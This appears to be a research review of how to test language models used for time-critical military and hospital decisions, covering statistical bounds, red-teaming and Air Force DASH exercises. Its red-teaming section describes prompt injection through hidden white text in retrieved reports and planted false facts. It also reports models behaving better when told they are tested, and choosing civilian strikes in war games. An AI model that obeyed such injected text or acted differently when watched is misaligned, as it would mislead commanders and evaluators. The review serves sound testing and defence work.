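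Workload and skill affect how people prompt the model and how well they check its answers. O'Brien proposes four levels of mental workload, from low to extremely high, and three of expertise, from novice to advanced. A novice may write a vaguer request and be less able to spot a wrong answer. An expert under heavy workload may make typing errors or stop checking facts. Testers who write every prompt themselves, carefully and at leisure, will miss these effects.

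A degraded network can slow or interrupt answers, cut off the model entirely, or force a switch to a weaker one. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a system that runs small models on a local computer because its users, Brazilian Air Force analysts, cannot send classified images over outside networks. If an organisation plans to use a local model as a backup, it also has to test that model and the process of switching between it and the main model.

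Goals can also change while the model is working. In some Gaia2 tasks, a friend replies halfway through to suggest a different time or place, and the model has to revise what it has already arranged. GPT-5 at its highest setting completed 40.4% of the tasks that required such adaptation, compared with 69.2% of those that only required carrying out a long series of actions. A military test could move a no-strike area or change the priority target after the model has started planning. The test should then check whether the model drops the parts of its plan that no longer apply.

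Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Three deadlines, four levels of workload and three of expertise make 36 combinations. Adding four states of the records (complete, incomplete, outdated and contradictory) and three of the network (normal, slow and down) makes 432, and each needs enough trials to give a reliable result. O'Brien advises testers to set priorities based on expected conditions and the needs of the people who will rely on the results.

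Bad conditions tend to occur together, so testing them one at a time, though cheaper, can miss failures. After a major accident, an emergency department has more patients, less time for each, incomplete records and perhaps staff borrowed from other wards. A nurse using a model may handle each of these problems separately but fail when they occur together. It is better to test a few realistic combinations, including the worst one in which the organisation still intends to use the model, than to test many conditions in isolation.

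### Measuring the person and the model together

O'Brien argues that testers should ask how well a system supports people's tasks "as part of a human-machine team" instead of asking whether the model can reason. Speed should also be tested for the whole team, because changing the model can also change how long people take. A faster model may write longer answers that take more time to read, or make more errors that someone has to find.

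The pilot study by Dantas and colleagues measured image analysts and the researchers' system separately. Four analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions with the help of a technical manual. They scored 8 out of 10 and took 26.5 minutes on average. The system also scored 8 and took 7.1 minutes. The study did not yet include analysts using the system, so these results don't show whether analysts would work almost four times as fast with it.

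The system took about 43 seconds per question and the analysts 159. If an analyst needs more than 116 seconds to confirm each answer in the manual, the system no longer saves time. Confirmation might take much less, because the system cites its sources, or it might take longer if the citation is wrong. The pair's accuracy is also uncertain. If the system and the analyst miss the same two questions, the pair may still score 8. If they miss different ones, it could score from 6 to 10, depending on whose answers the analyst accepts.

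Testers should start the clock when the need for a decision arises and stop it when someone has carried the decision out. To show where delays arise, they should also record when the person sends the request, when a usable answer appears and when the person decides. An answer that appears word by word becomes usable when the person has enough to act on, not when the first word appears.

Each case then ends in a right action in time, a wrong action in time, a late action or no action. Testers should report all four, because a wrong strike and a missed opportunity do different kinds of harm, and a single success rate would hide that difference. The comparison with people working without the model should cover several deadlines. The model may add little when an expert has plenty of time, and when the deadline is very short, asking it may use up time the expert needed to decide. The model is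 worth using only between those limits, and the performance curves for people with and without it show whether such a range exists and where.

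## How many trials are enough, and how long does the result stay valid?

Even a realistic test covers only a sample of cases, so testers have to estimate how often the system might fail in future cases and how long that estimate will stay valid. Here a trial is one scenario run from start to finish under the real deadline, and a wrong or late result counts as a failure.

### What a run without failures shows

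If a system fails with probability p in every trial and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. About 300 trials without a failure support the claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 support a failure rate below 0.1%. Kaur (2026) calculates the exact numbers as 299 and 2,995 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Lijo's figure of 352 clean drafts comes from the same rule, applied to the error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile.

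In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to doctors and surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has done a new operation 50 times without one can only rule out a risk above about 6%.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds adds to the pessimism. Suppose each of a targeting tool's three steps passes 300 trials without a failure. Adding the three bounds allows a failure rate of up to 3% for the whole tool. Testers who ran the whole tool 300 times without a failure could claim a rate of at most 1%.

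A test may also have to support several claims at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted 5% risk of a wrong conclusion among them. If a hospital sets a 0.1% limit for each of five kinds of dangerous error, each limit needs 99% confidence, and the number of clean trials needed rises from 2,995 to 4,603. The same trials can be used to test all five limits.

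Requiring a test with no failures rejects many good systems. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can instead plan 628 trials and allow two failures, which supports the same 1% bound and gives this system a 39% chance of passing. They have to choose the plan before they start, because if they repeat the 299-trial test until a run has no failures, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

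### Why repeats count for less

Testers often run each scenario several times because a model's answers vary. These runs are not independent, because two runs of the same scenario are more alike than runs of two different scenarios. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how consistently Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused harmful requests. A single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of the requests, and the majority of three runs matched it for 95%. A few repeats help catch scenarios where a single run would be misleading, but later ones add little.

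The usual correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A correlation of 0 means that a repeat is as informative as a new scenario, and 1 means that every repeat gives the same result. With 30 scenarios, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials carry the information of about 55. Zero failures then support only "below about 5%".

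Kaur calls this correction a first-order approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows each scenario its own failure rate. In this example, that model gives a bound of 3.4%. Both bounds are much weaker than the 1% that testers could claim after running 300 different scenarios once each.

In Lijo's experiment, the model wrote 140 drafts without a natural error, and Lijo calculates an upper bound of 2.1% on the rate of such errors. Lijo calls this bound generous because the 140 drafts covered only 20 sets of company filings. If drafts from the same filings always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 20 independent trials and the bound would be about 14%.

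Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers had reported. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used as the number of independent trials, and a "0%" reported without the number of trials may not be exactly zero. Kaur reviewed nine developers' documents and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the developers reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

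### Stopping a test early

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts it to AI agents. Suppose testers want to know whether a system fails 1% or 5% of the time, and accept a 5% risk of mistaking either rate for the other. They track how many times more probable the results so far would be at a 5% failure rate than at 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5.

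The limits are 19 and 1/19, because 0.95/0.05 = 19. The testers conclude that the failure rate is 5% when the ratio reaches 19, and they accept 1% when it falls to 1/19. Accepting 1% takes 72 straight passes, while two failures in the first eight trials are enough to reject it. One failure cancels out about 39 passes, so a system that fails once needs 111 passes in total.

On average, the test needs roughly 110 trials for a system that fails 1% of the time and 70 for one that fails 5% of the time. A fixed-length test with the same risks needs 181. In Bhardwaj's experiments with AI agents, stopping early reduced the number of trials by 78%.

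Accepting the lower rate does not prove that the system fails at most 1% of the time. By the rule of three, 72 clean trials support only the claim that it fails less than about 4% of the time. The 5% risks of error apply to systems that fail exactly 1% or 5% of the time, and are not guaranteed for rates in between. A system that fails 2% of the time would pass roughly 70% of tests, and one that fails 2.5% of the time would pass about half.

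A buyer who needs to rule out a 1% failure rate should therefore make 1% the rate to reject. Testing 0.1% against 1% takes 326 straight passes to accept a system, slightly more than the 299 the ordinary test requires. Most of the saving in trials then comes from rejecting bad systems quickly.

Bhardwaj uses a third verdict, "inconclusive", when the budget runs out before the evidence is strong enough for a pass or a fail. If the required pass rate is 85%, then 90 passes in 100 trials are inconclusive, while 180 in 200 are enough to pass. An organisation in a hurry to deploy a model may be tempted to treat an inconclusive result as a pass.

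### What testing takes for granted

All these calculations assume that the system people use behaves like the one testers examined. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices, counting a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They identified eight assumptions about the system that these practices rely on, and they argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

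| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents put together new actions as they work |
| Specifiable inputs | They know what kinds of input the system will receive | Agents look for their own sources |
| Fixed connections | The tools and databases stay the same | Agents can gain new tools and partners after approval |
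| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of stable behaviour | Small early differences grow, and memory links one run to the next |
| Evidence currency | Results hold until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without any declared change |
| Objective stability | The goal stays as it was when they designed the test | Agents revise their priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other text that no specification covers |
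| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents act faster and change more than an operator can follow |

How much testers can learn from each trial depends on whether they can repeat it. Before every trial, they should restore the same model, settings, tools and memory, so that one run cannot influence the next. They can then repeat the run to measure how much the agent's behavior varies when nothing has changed. Without that measurement, they cannot distinguish a real change from chance. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs.

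A test result can go out of date when the supplier changes the model. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of customers' requests to the right department on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, because the company that supplies the model has changed it without notice. About 50 trials before the change and 50 after it would reveal a drop this large nine times out of ten, but nobody knows there is a reason to run them. Smaller drops take many more trials to detect, about 470 of each version for a fall from 95% to 90%.

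Results can also go out of date when only an agent's memory changes, as with the naval agent described earlier, whose version number stayed the same. Running 3,000 clean trials with an empty memory would give testers little evidence about the same agent after a month at sea. Some trials should therefore start from copies of memories that agents built up in real use.

Objective stability affects what counts as a failure. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system coordinates several levels of command and changes their priorities as events unfold. It may change them because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the output looks the same either way. Testers who score against the original goal will mark sensible adaptation as failure, but if they accept every change they will miss the misreadings. No standard measure separates the two, but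 testers can at least run a scenario with and without the new intelligence. If the priorities change in the same way both times, the intelligence did not cause the change.

### Keeping the evidence current

A regression set is a fixed collection of scenarios that testers rerun after each change. Because the scenarios stay the same, a difference in the results is more likely to come from the system. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each costs $25,000 to $75,000 for a complex agent, at $5 to $15 per run. Comparing the agent's steps and tool use, as well as its passes and failures, can reveal a change with fewer runs. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method detected changes 86% of the time, while counting only passes and failures detected none. But an agent that works differently may work just as well, so people still have to examine the change.

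A regression set becomes less useful for estimating the failure rate as developers correct the failures it reveals, because the system will then do better on those scenarios than on new ones. Testers need a fresh sample for each new bound and should keep it from the developers.

Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, including its starting memory. Testers would periodically give the copy a sample of inputs from real use and compare its answers with the live system's. A growing difference shows that accumulated memory is changing the system's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the change is for the worse.

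An announced update or a change in behaviour can trigger a retest. When a supplier announces an update, screening rules can determine which earlier results still apply. Under a related US Food and Drug Administration arrangement, a medical device manufacturer agrees a limited range of future modifications in advance. For unannounced changes, monitoring software can raise an alarm when behaviour moves too far from its baseline. If the software keeps updating that baseline, it may treat slow deterioration as normal, so it also needs a fixed reference. Richard and colleagues consider it an open question how large a change should trigger a retest.

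Expiry dates guard against changes that don't trigger a retest. The paper proposes setting conditions under which evidence expires and naming someone to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. For example, a hospital might treat its test results for a triage model as expired after 90 days, or immediately if it changes its patient records system. A named doctor would then have to renew the evidence or switch the model off.

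An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which an organisation claims a system works. Developers of self-driving cars specify weather, road types and speeds, then test scenarios within those limits. A hospital could similarly limit its claim to adult patients on ordinary shifts. Richard and colleagues warn that the method transfers only partly to war, where conditions are harder to list in advance and an enemy can deliberately create ones that testers left out.

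The envelope also has to match the trials. If 300 triage trials are all clean but only 6 involve a major accident, they support a claim of "below 1%" for that mixture of cases, but only "below 39%" for major accidents. To extend the stronger claim to major accidents, the hospital needs many more trials of that kind. Otherwise, staff should stop using the model when a major accident happens. Kaur notes more generally that a clean test sets no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the test cases to the real ones.

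### The load when models change every month

The US military's policy of fielding new models within 30 days makes frequent replacement a practical concern. If a model is replaced every 30 days and testers have to show a 0.1% bound each time, they need

2,995 / 30 ≈ 100 clean trials a day

without a break. If they spread the trials over the whole month, the result arrives just as the model leaves service. To finish in five days and leave 25 days of use, they need about 600 trials a day.

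Software can run many trials of a model at once, but testing a model with its operator takes the operator's time. At one minute per trial, 2,995 trials take about 50 hours. If an expert then needs five minutes to score each result, scoring takes about another 250 hours for every new model. At Bhardwaj's prices for a complex agent, the runs alone would cost $15,000 to $45,000. If each scenario were run ten times and those runs had a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction for correlated runs would raise the number needed to about 550 a day.

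A 1% bound needs only 10 trials a day, but in a department that sees 200 patients a day, it allows up to 60 failures a month, compared with 6 for a 0.1% bound. Testers could also carry over evidence from the previous model, and Bhardwaj describes a version of the test that can account for a system's earlier pass rate. This saves trials only to the extent that the new model behaves like the old one, which is largely what testers are trying to find out.

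### Errors too rare to count

A commander may care more about a single strike on a hospital than about ordinary mistakes, but clean trials provide little evidence about errors this rare. A system that makes a catastrophic error once in 100,000 decisions has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 trials without one. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572 clean trials, or about 10,000 a day for a model with a 30-day life. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the practical limit. For any rate below about 1 in 70,000, 100,000 clean trials would not even double the odds that the true rate is half that rate rather than the rate itself.

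One reply is that testers should sample more heavily from cases where an error would do the most harm. Suppose 1% of proposed strikes are near a hospital. An ordinary sample of 3,000 strikes would include about 30 of them, and 30 clean trials support only a failure rate below 10% for such strikes. If testers use half of their 3,000 trials on strikes near hospitals, 1,500 clean results bound the failure rate for those strikes at 0.2%. Since these strikes make up 1% of the total, such failures can affect at most 1 strike in 50,000. An ordinary sample would need about 150,000 clean trials to support the same bound.

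This works only for dangers that testers can recognise in advance. If the model swaps two digits in a map reference, a strike planned against an empty depot can hit a school. Testers would have counted that strike among the 99% that look harmless, and the 1,500 trials left for those cannot rule out an error in 1 case in 500. The share of dangerous cases can also change, for instance if an enemy moves its launchers closer to hospitals.

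Searching for a particular fault can be more efficient than sampling. Kaur considers a search that would expose 90% of unsafe models but also falsely flag 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. In Kaur's example, sampling would take about 4,400 clean trials to raise the odds that much. But testers have to suspect the fault in the first place, and to know that the search succeeds 90% of the time, they have to try it on a model that they know has the fault.

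For errors too rare to detect in a practical number of trials, Kaur recommends that developers say openly that clean trials cannot rule them out and name the other evidence they rely on. For example, a rule that blocks every strike on a listed hospital works however rarely the model proposes one, as long as the list and the target's coordinates are correct.

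## What can red-teaming find in a decision-support model?

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries or difficult users to find a system's failures. *AI Red Teaming*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats it as one part of a system's wider testing and evaluation. Random trials estimate how often a model fails on ordinary cases, but they rarely turn up unusual ones. A red team looks for those unusual cases, and even one failure it can reproduce is useful.

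### The steps of a red-team test

The organisers first define the harm they are looking for. "Unsafe advice" is too vague, because two testers may disagree about whether they have found it. For a triage model, the harm might be any output that places a patient who needs immediate treatment in a lower category. For a targeting tool, it might be a recommendation to strike a protected site. A late answer can also count. If a decision must be made within one minute, a request that takes the model ten minutes to process has caused a failure.

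The people planning the test then decide how much access and time the testers get. Testers who have only the chat window find the failures an ordinary user could provoke. Those who can also read the developer's instructions and alter the documents the model retrieves will find more in a day, but a real opponent may not have all of that access. Testers also need far more time than a user has to make a decision, because they may search for a week to find a request that makes the model fail in ten seconds.

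Testers should save the exact input, documents, settings and output of every attempt, including those the model handled well. They should also rerun each failure, because the same request can produce different answers.

The severity of a failure depends on the harm it would do and on whether a reviewer would catch it in time. Suppose a reviewer has 30 seconds. One fault would cause 1,000 units of harm if missed, but reviewers notice it in six seconds on average. Another would cause 100 units, but reviewers take ten minutes on average to find it. By the law of detection, reviewers miss the first in 0.7% of cases and the second in 95%. The first fault therefore causes an average of about 7 units of harm per occurrence, and the second about 95. If the two are equally common, the developer should fix the second first.

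After a repair, testers rerun the failed case, variations on it and a set of ordinary cases, since the change may have caused new errors. They should also time the repaired system. Adding a second model to check every answer, for example, may fix the fault but take up 20 seconds that the reviewer needed.

### Who does the searching

Doctors and officers are best at finding bad advice that looks sensible. An emergency doctor knows that an older patient having a heart attack may complain only of tiredness, and can write a case to test whether the model misses the heart attack, an error that an engineer might not notice.

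Security testers assume an opponent could have written any of the model's input. They may know little about medicine or tactics, so they need an expert to tell them which altered recommendation would do the most damage.

Automated search uses software to write and run thousands of variations of a prompt. It can cover far more wordings than people can, but it finds only the failures that its scoring method can detect. It works well when an expert has already found one failure and wants to know how far the problem extends.

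### The Pentagon's medical pilot

In autumn 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in which military medical staff red-teamed language models. Over 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three popular models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the official announcement of January 2025, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

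The participants were volunteers who used fictional patients, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* (2025). The organisers masked the models' identities to prevent bias. A spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias, but gave few other details and did not name the models.

That is about four findings per person. The announcement does not give the number of attempts, the severity of the findings or how many experts confirmed, so readers cannot tell from the published figures how dangerous the models were or which was safest. The pilot does show that clinical staff can produce a large amount of test material.

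The office said it would turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future products and was writing a playbook so other parts of the department could run similar exercises. Military clinics have since adopted a related tool, which records appointments and drafts the clinical notes. The Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) reports that the agency offered the tool to about 400 clinicians in a trial between 31 October and 11 December 2025 and introduced it worldwide in 2026. A clinician must review and sign each note. The agency credits the trial's success for the wider rollout and does not mention the red-team exercise, so it is unclear whether the 800 findings affected the choice or testing of the tool.

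### Strikes on civilians in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) used 90 simulated air conflicts to test which targets language models would choose. Each conflict involved six fictional countries, all played by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Each model played 30 conflicts, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

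The main legal measure was the number of strikes on civilian targets, which appear to violate the rule in international humanitarian law that attackers must distinguish civilians from military objectives. Drinkall counted dual-use strikes separately because they can be lawful, depending on the military gain and the expected harm to civilians. To measure moral risk, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of casualties, averaged from three real attacks. These averages ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

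| Model | Civilian strikes per conflict | Conflicts with a civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per conflict | Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | Same, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.5 | 67% | 17.4 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | about 33% | 16.8 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.9 | 17% | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 chose reliably more civilian strikes than Gemini-2.5, but GPT-4o did not differ reliably from either. Region made no reliable difference to civilian strikes. For all three models, expected harm per strike rose as the conflict went on, so a red team that examined only a model's first recommendation would have underestimated that harm.

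The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a conflict, so even LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes made up only about 1.4% of that maximum. Drinkall notes that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human players for comparison. The study is good evidence that these models would sometimes choose an apparently unlawful target, but its percentages apply only to this game.

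The models are also several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the simulation with current ones. The closest later test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is quite different. It gave nine newer models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Military law experts wrote checklists, which three language models used to score the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 92.0% of the legal limits that applied, GPT-5.4 Pro with 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 85.0%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31% and 39%. The three scoring models were also among the nine tested, which may have raised their own scores.

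Models mostly broke the law in these scenarios because they failed to recognise that a legal limit applied. Refusal was an unreliable sign of legal judgement, since GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of scenarios while Claude Opus 4.6, which complied with the law more often, refused 8.1%. A red team could test whether models recognise legal limits by mentioning a site's protected status only in passing, for instance in a supply report which notes that a warehouse is sheltering refugees.

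Making a model faster can also reduce its compliance with the law. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models to a quarter of their original precision, the average time per decision fell from 27–31 seconds to 17–20, and compliance fell to between 8% and 15%. An organisation that compresses a model to meet a deadline should repeat the legal tests afterwards.

### Instructions hidden in documents

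A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text. Developers mark the parts and train the model to treat documents only as information, but this training does not always work. If a retrieved report contains an instruction for AI systems to ignore a certain vehicle, the model may follow it and leave the vehicle out of its recommendation. The instruction may be in white text on a white page, which software can read but a person cannot see.

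A recommendation altered by hidden text in a source document can look like any other, with a clear reason attached, and the problem is visible only in the document itself. If an answer draws on five reports that each take two minutes to read, a careful check takes ten minutes, but an officer with 30 seconds can read only a quarter of one report. Asking the model again doesn't help much, because it reads the same document each time, and the hidden text may also mislead a model used to judge the answer.

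A red team can test for this weakness by running the same case with a clean document and an altered one. It should repeat both versions because outputs vary. If the model drops the vehicle in 1 of 20 clean runs and 14 of 20 altered runs, the added text is almost certainly responsible. Developers can strip out invisible text and restrict the model to trusted sources, although a trusted source, such as an ally's report, may quote an enemy message. Fixed rules on what an agent may do limit the damage even when an attack succeeds.

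An opponent can plant false facts in the model's input as well as hidden instructions. For example, a report may describe a launcher that is really a decoy. The model may then reason correctly from false information. Removing hidden instructions would not prevent this, so testers should try both kinds of attack.

### DARPA's SABER programme

Documents are only one way to attack a military system. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, also lists the physical surroundings, sensors, data pipelines and communication links. Bastian manages SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which aims to build a red team to test AI systems in realistic battlefield conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most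 demonstrations of attacks have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the AI.

The 24-month plan begins with four months of preparation. Red teams then spend nine months on exercises against self-driving ground vehicles, repeat the exercises with drones, and write up their findings. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that testers will get different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much access matters.

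DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER yet. The software company Kitware (2026) announced its two-year SABER contract in May 2026 and described its field tests as future work. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The results will concern vehicles and drones, so they may not apply to a language model that advises a commander.

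### What a red team can miss

Red-teaming can reveal failures in a decision-support model, but not how often they occur in use. Testers choose cases that they think are likely to cause failures, so 50 failures in 1,000 attempts do not mean that 5% of real outputs will be wrong. Estimating the failure rate in use requires a separate sample of realistic cases.

The findings also depend on who is looking. Two teams that work separately can estimate how much they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals:

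estimated number of faults = (faults found by team A × faults found by team B) / faults found by both

If one red team finds 40 faults in a model, another finds 30, and 12 of those faults were found by both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 58, which leaves about 42. The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher.

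A model may also behave better because it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, military and civilian casualties, and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times in its plain form and ten times after the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

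That sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The models' apparent priorities also changed. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success. The relative weight of civilian casualties did not reliably increase overall.

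Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and a real red team would seldom make its tests so obvious. Still, passing an obvious test is weak evidence that a model will behave well in ordinary use. Testers should write requests in the same form as real ones and run some cases both with and without signs of a test. If the results differ greatly, the obvious tests are unreliable.

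### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

A doctor on a red team might find that a triage model assigns level 2 on the Emergency Severity Index to a man with chest pain, but the less urgent level 3 to a woman with the same symptoms. The testers would then save the case as a test, which the model passes only if it gives both patients the level that experts chose.

They then write 200 pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex, covering many complaints, ages and note styles. Doctors remove any pair in which sex should affect the urgency level, such as abdominal pain that could come from a pregnancy. The testers also run each case twice unchanged. If the level changes in 12 of 200 identical pairs and in 30 of the 200 pairs that differ by sex, chance variation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If women get the less urgent level in 25 of those 30, the model has a consistent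 bias.

The developer might respond by telling the model to ignore sex when it assesses chest pain. The original case would then pass, but women with breathing problems might still get the wrong level. Testers can detect a narrow fix like this by giving the developer half of the pairs and keeping the other half secret. If the model improves only on the pairs the developer has seen, the underlying fault remains.

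Testers can then add the pairs to the regression set they run on every new version. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to keep a shared repository of benchmarks and to make red-teaming possible before deployment. With a similar repository, a hospital buying a different triage model could run the same 200 pairs on it before using it on patients.

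## What can a sandboxed exercise show?

A sandboxed exercise is a realistic trial in which actual operators use the model but its outputs have no real effects. Red teams and real-time software benchmarks mostly test the model by itself. An exercise can also measure how long a crew takes to turn the model's suggestions into a decision, and how good that decision is. The organisers can safely let a bad plan go ahead to see whether anyone stops it.

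The main public example is a US Air Force series that began in 2025, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH.

### How the DASH experiments work

Battle managers direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets while an operation is under way. In each DASH experiment, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one part of that job. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first experiment, held in April 2025. Four companies and an Air Force team built software that proposes which actions are possible and permitted in a given situation. US and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new tools. With the tools, the average time to a decision fell sevenfold. The tools also produced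 three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to people's.

The crews always had the tools in the second battle, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A group that fought both battles without tools would have shown how much.

DASH-2, held in July 2025, was about choosing the best weapon system for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes 45-minute simulations in which the software gave battle managers a ranked list of options, often with reasons. Developers often sat beside the managers and used their comments to improve the software. That is a good way to build a tool, but it makes the final test easier because the developers have learned what these managers and this kind of scenario require.

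### Which tools were language models?

The Air Force has not published a list of the DASH tools that used language models. It kept the companies in DASH-2 and DASH-3 anonymous, and officials mostly speak of "algorithms" and "microservices" (small programs that each do one job). One company, Raft, has described its own entry. According to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, a program called StarSage made the decisions, while a second platform combined data, AI agents and language models. Raft reports that StarSage identified and responded to hostile formations correctly 99% of the time, in under two seconds, but does not say whether StarSage contains a language model.

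At least one DASH entry therefore included language models, but nobody outside the programme can tell how much the models contributed to the results. The experiments are useful evidence about how people work with very fast planning software, but they cannot provide an error rate for language models.

### Ten options in eight seconds

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in DASH-2, software produced 10 courses of action in about 8 seconds, while a crew took 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind DASH, gave reporters these figures. Some of the software's options would not have worked. In Claude's example, the software chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can prevent the weapon from detecting its target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI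 writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

Published figures for the speed-up in DASH-2 range from 16-fold to 400-fold. The crew took 16 minutes to produce a complete set of options and the software took 8 seconds, a 120-fold difference. Breaking Defense reached 400 by dividing each time by the number of options produced, which gives 320 seconds per option for the crew and 0.8 for the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster, but did not explain what was being timed.

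None of these figures measures how long it takes to get a plan that a crew is willing to approve. If a battle manager spends one minute checking each of the 10 options, the process takes just over 10 minutes, only 1.6 times faster than the crew. Checking only the top-ranked option would bring the total to 68 seconds, 14 times faster than the crew, but the crew would then depend on the software's ranking.

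The problem is much larger for the two companies that each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. Even at one minute per solution, reviewing one company's output would take

6,000 / 60 = 100 staff-hours

The Department of War said the software was as accurate as people. It also said the software generated 30 times as many options as people did, so at the same error rate it would generate 30 times as many wrong ones. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's software were valid, and officials said a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. To confirm that, the company would have to make the change and test it on new problems.

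The large number of solutions also provides little evidence about reliability on other problems. There are about 300 solutions to each of the 20 or so problems. If validity has a correlation of 0.5 among solutions to the same problem, the usual correction for repeated trials reduces the 6,000 solutions to the equivalent of about 40 independent ones.

### The best machine against the human crews

DASH-3, in September 2025, required more complete plans, including support such as refuelling and reconnaissance. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human crews' plans. The crews took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

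The 97% is the highest score among tools from seven teams, and the best of seven will look better than it is when the test is short. For example, if all seven tools were really right 85% of the time and judges scored 20 plans from each, the top score would average about 95%. Such luck cannot account for a 49-point gap, but it could make the best tool look several points better than it would on new problems.

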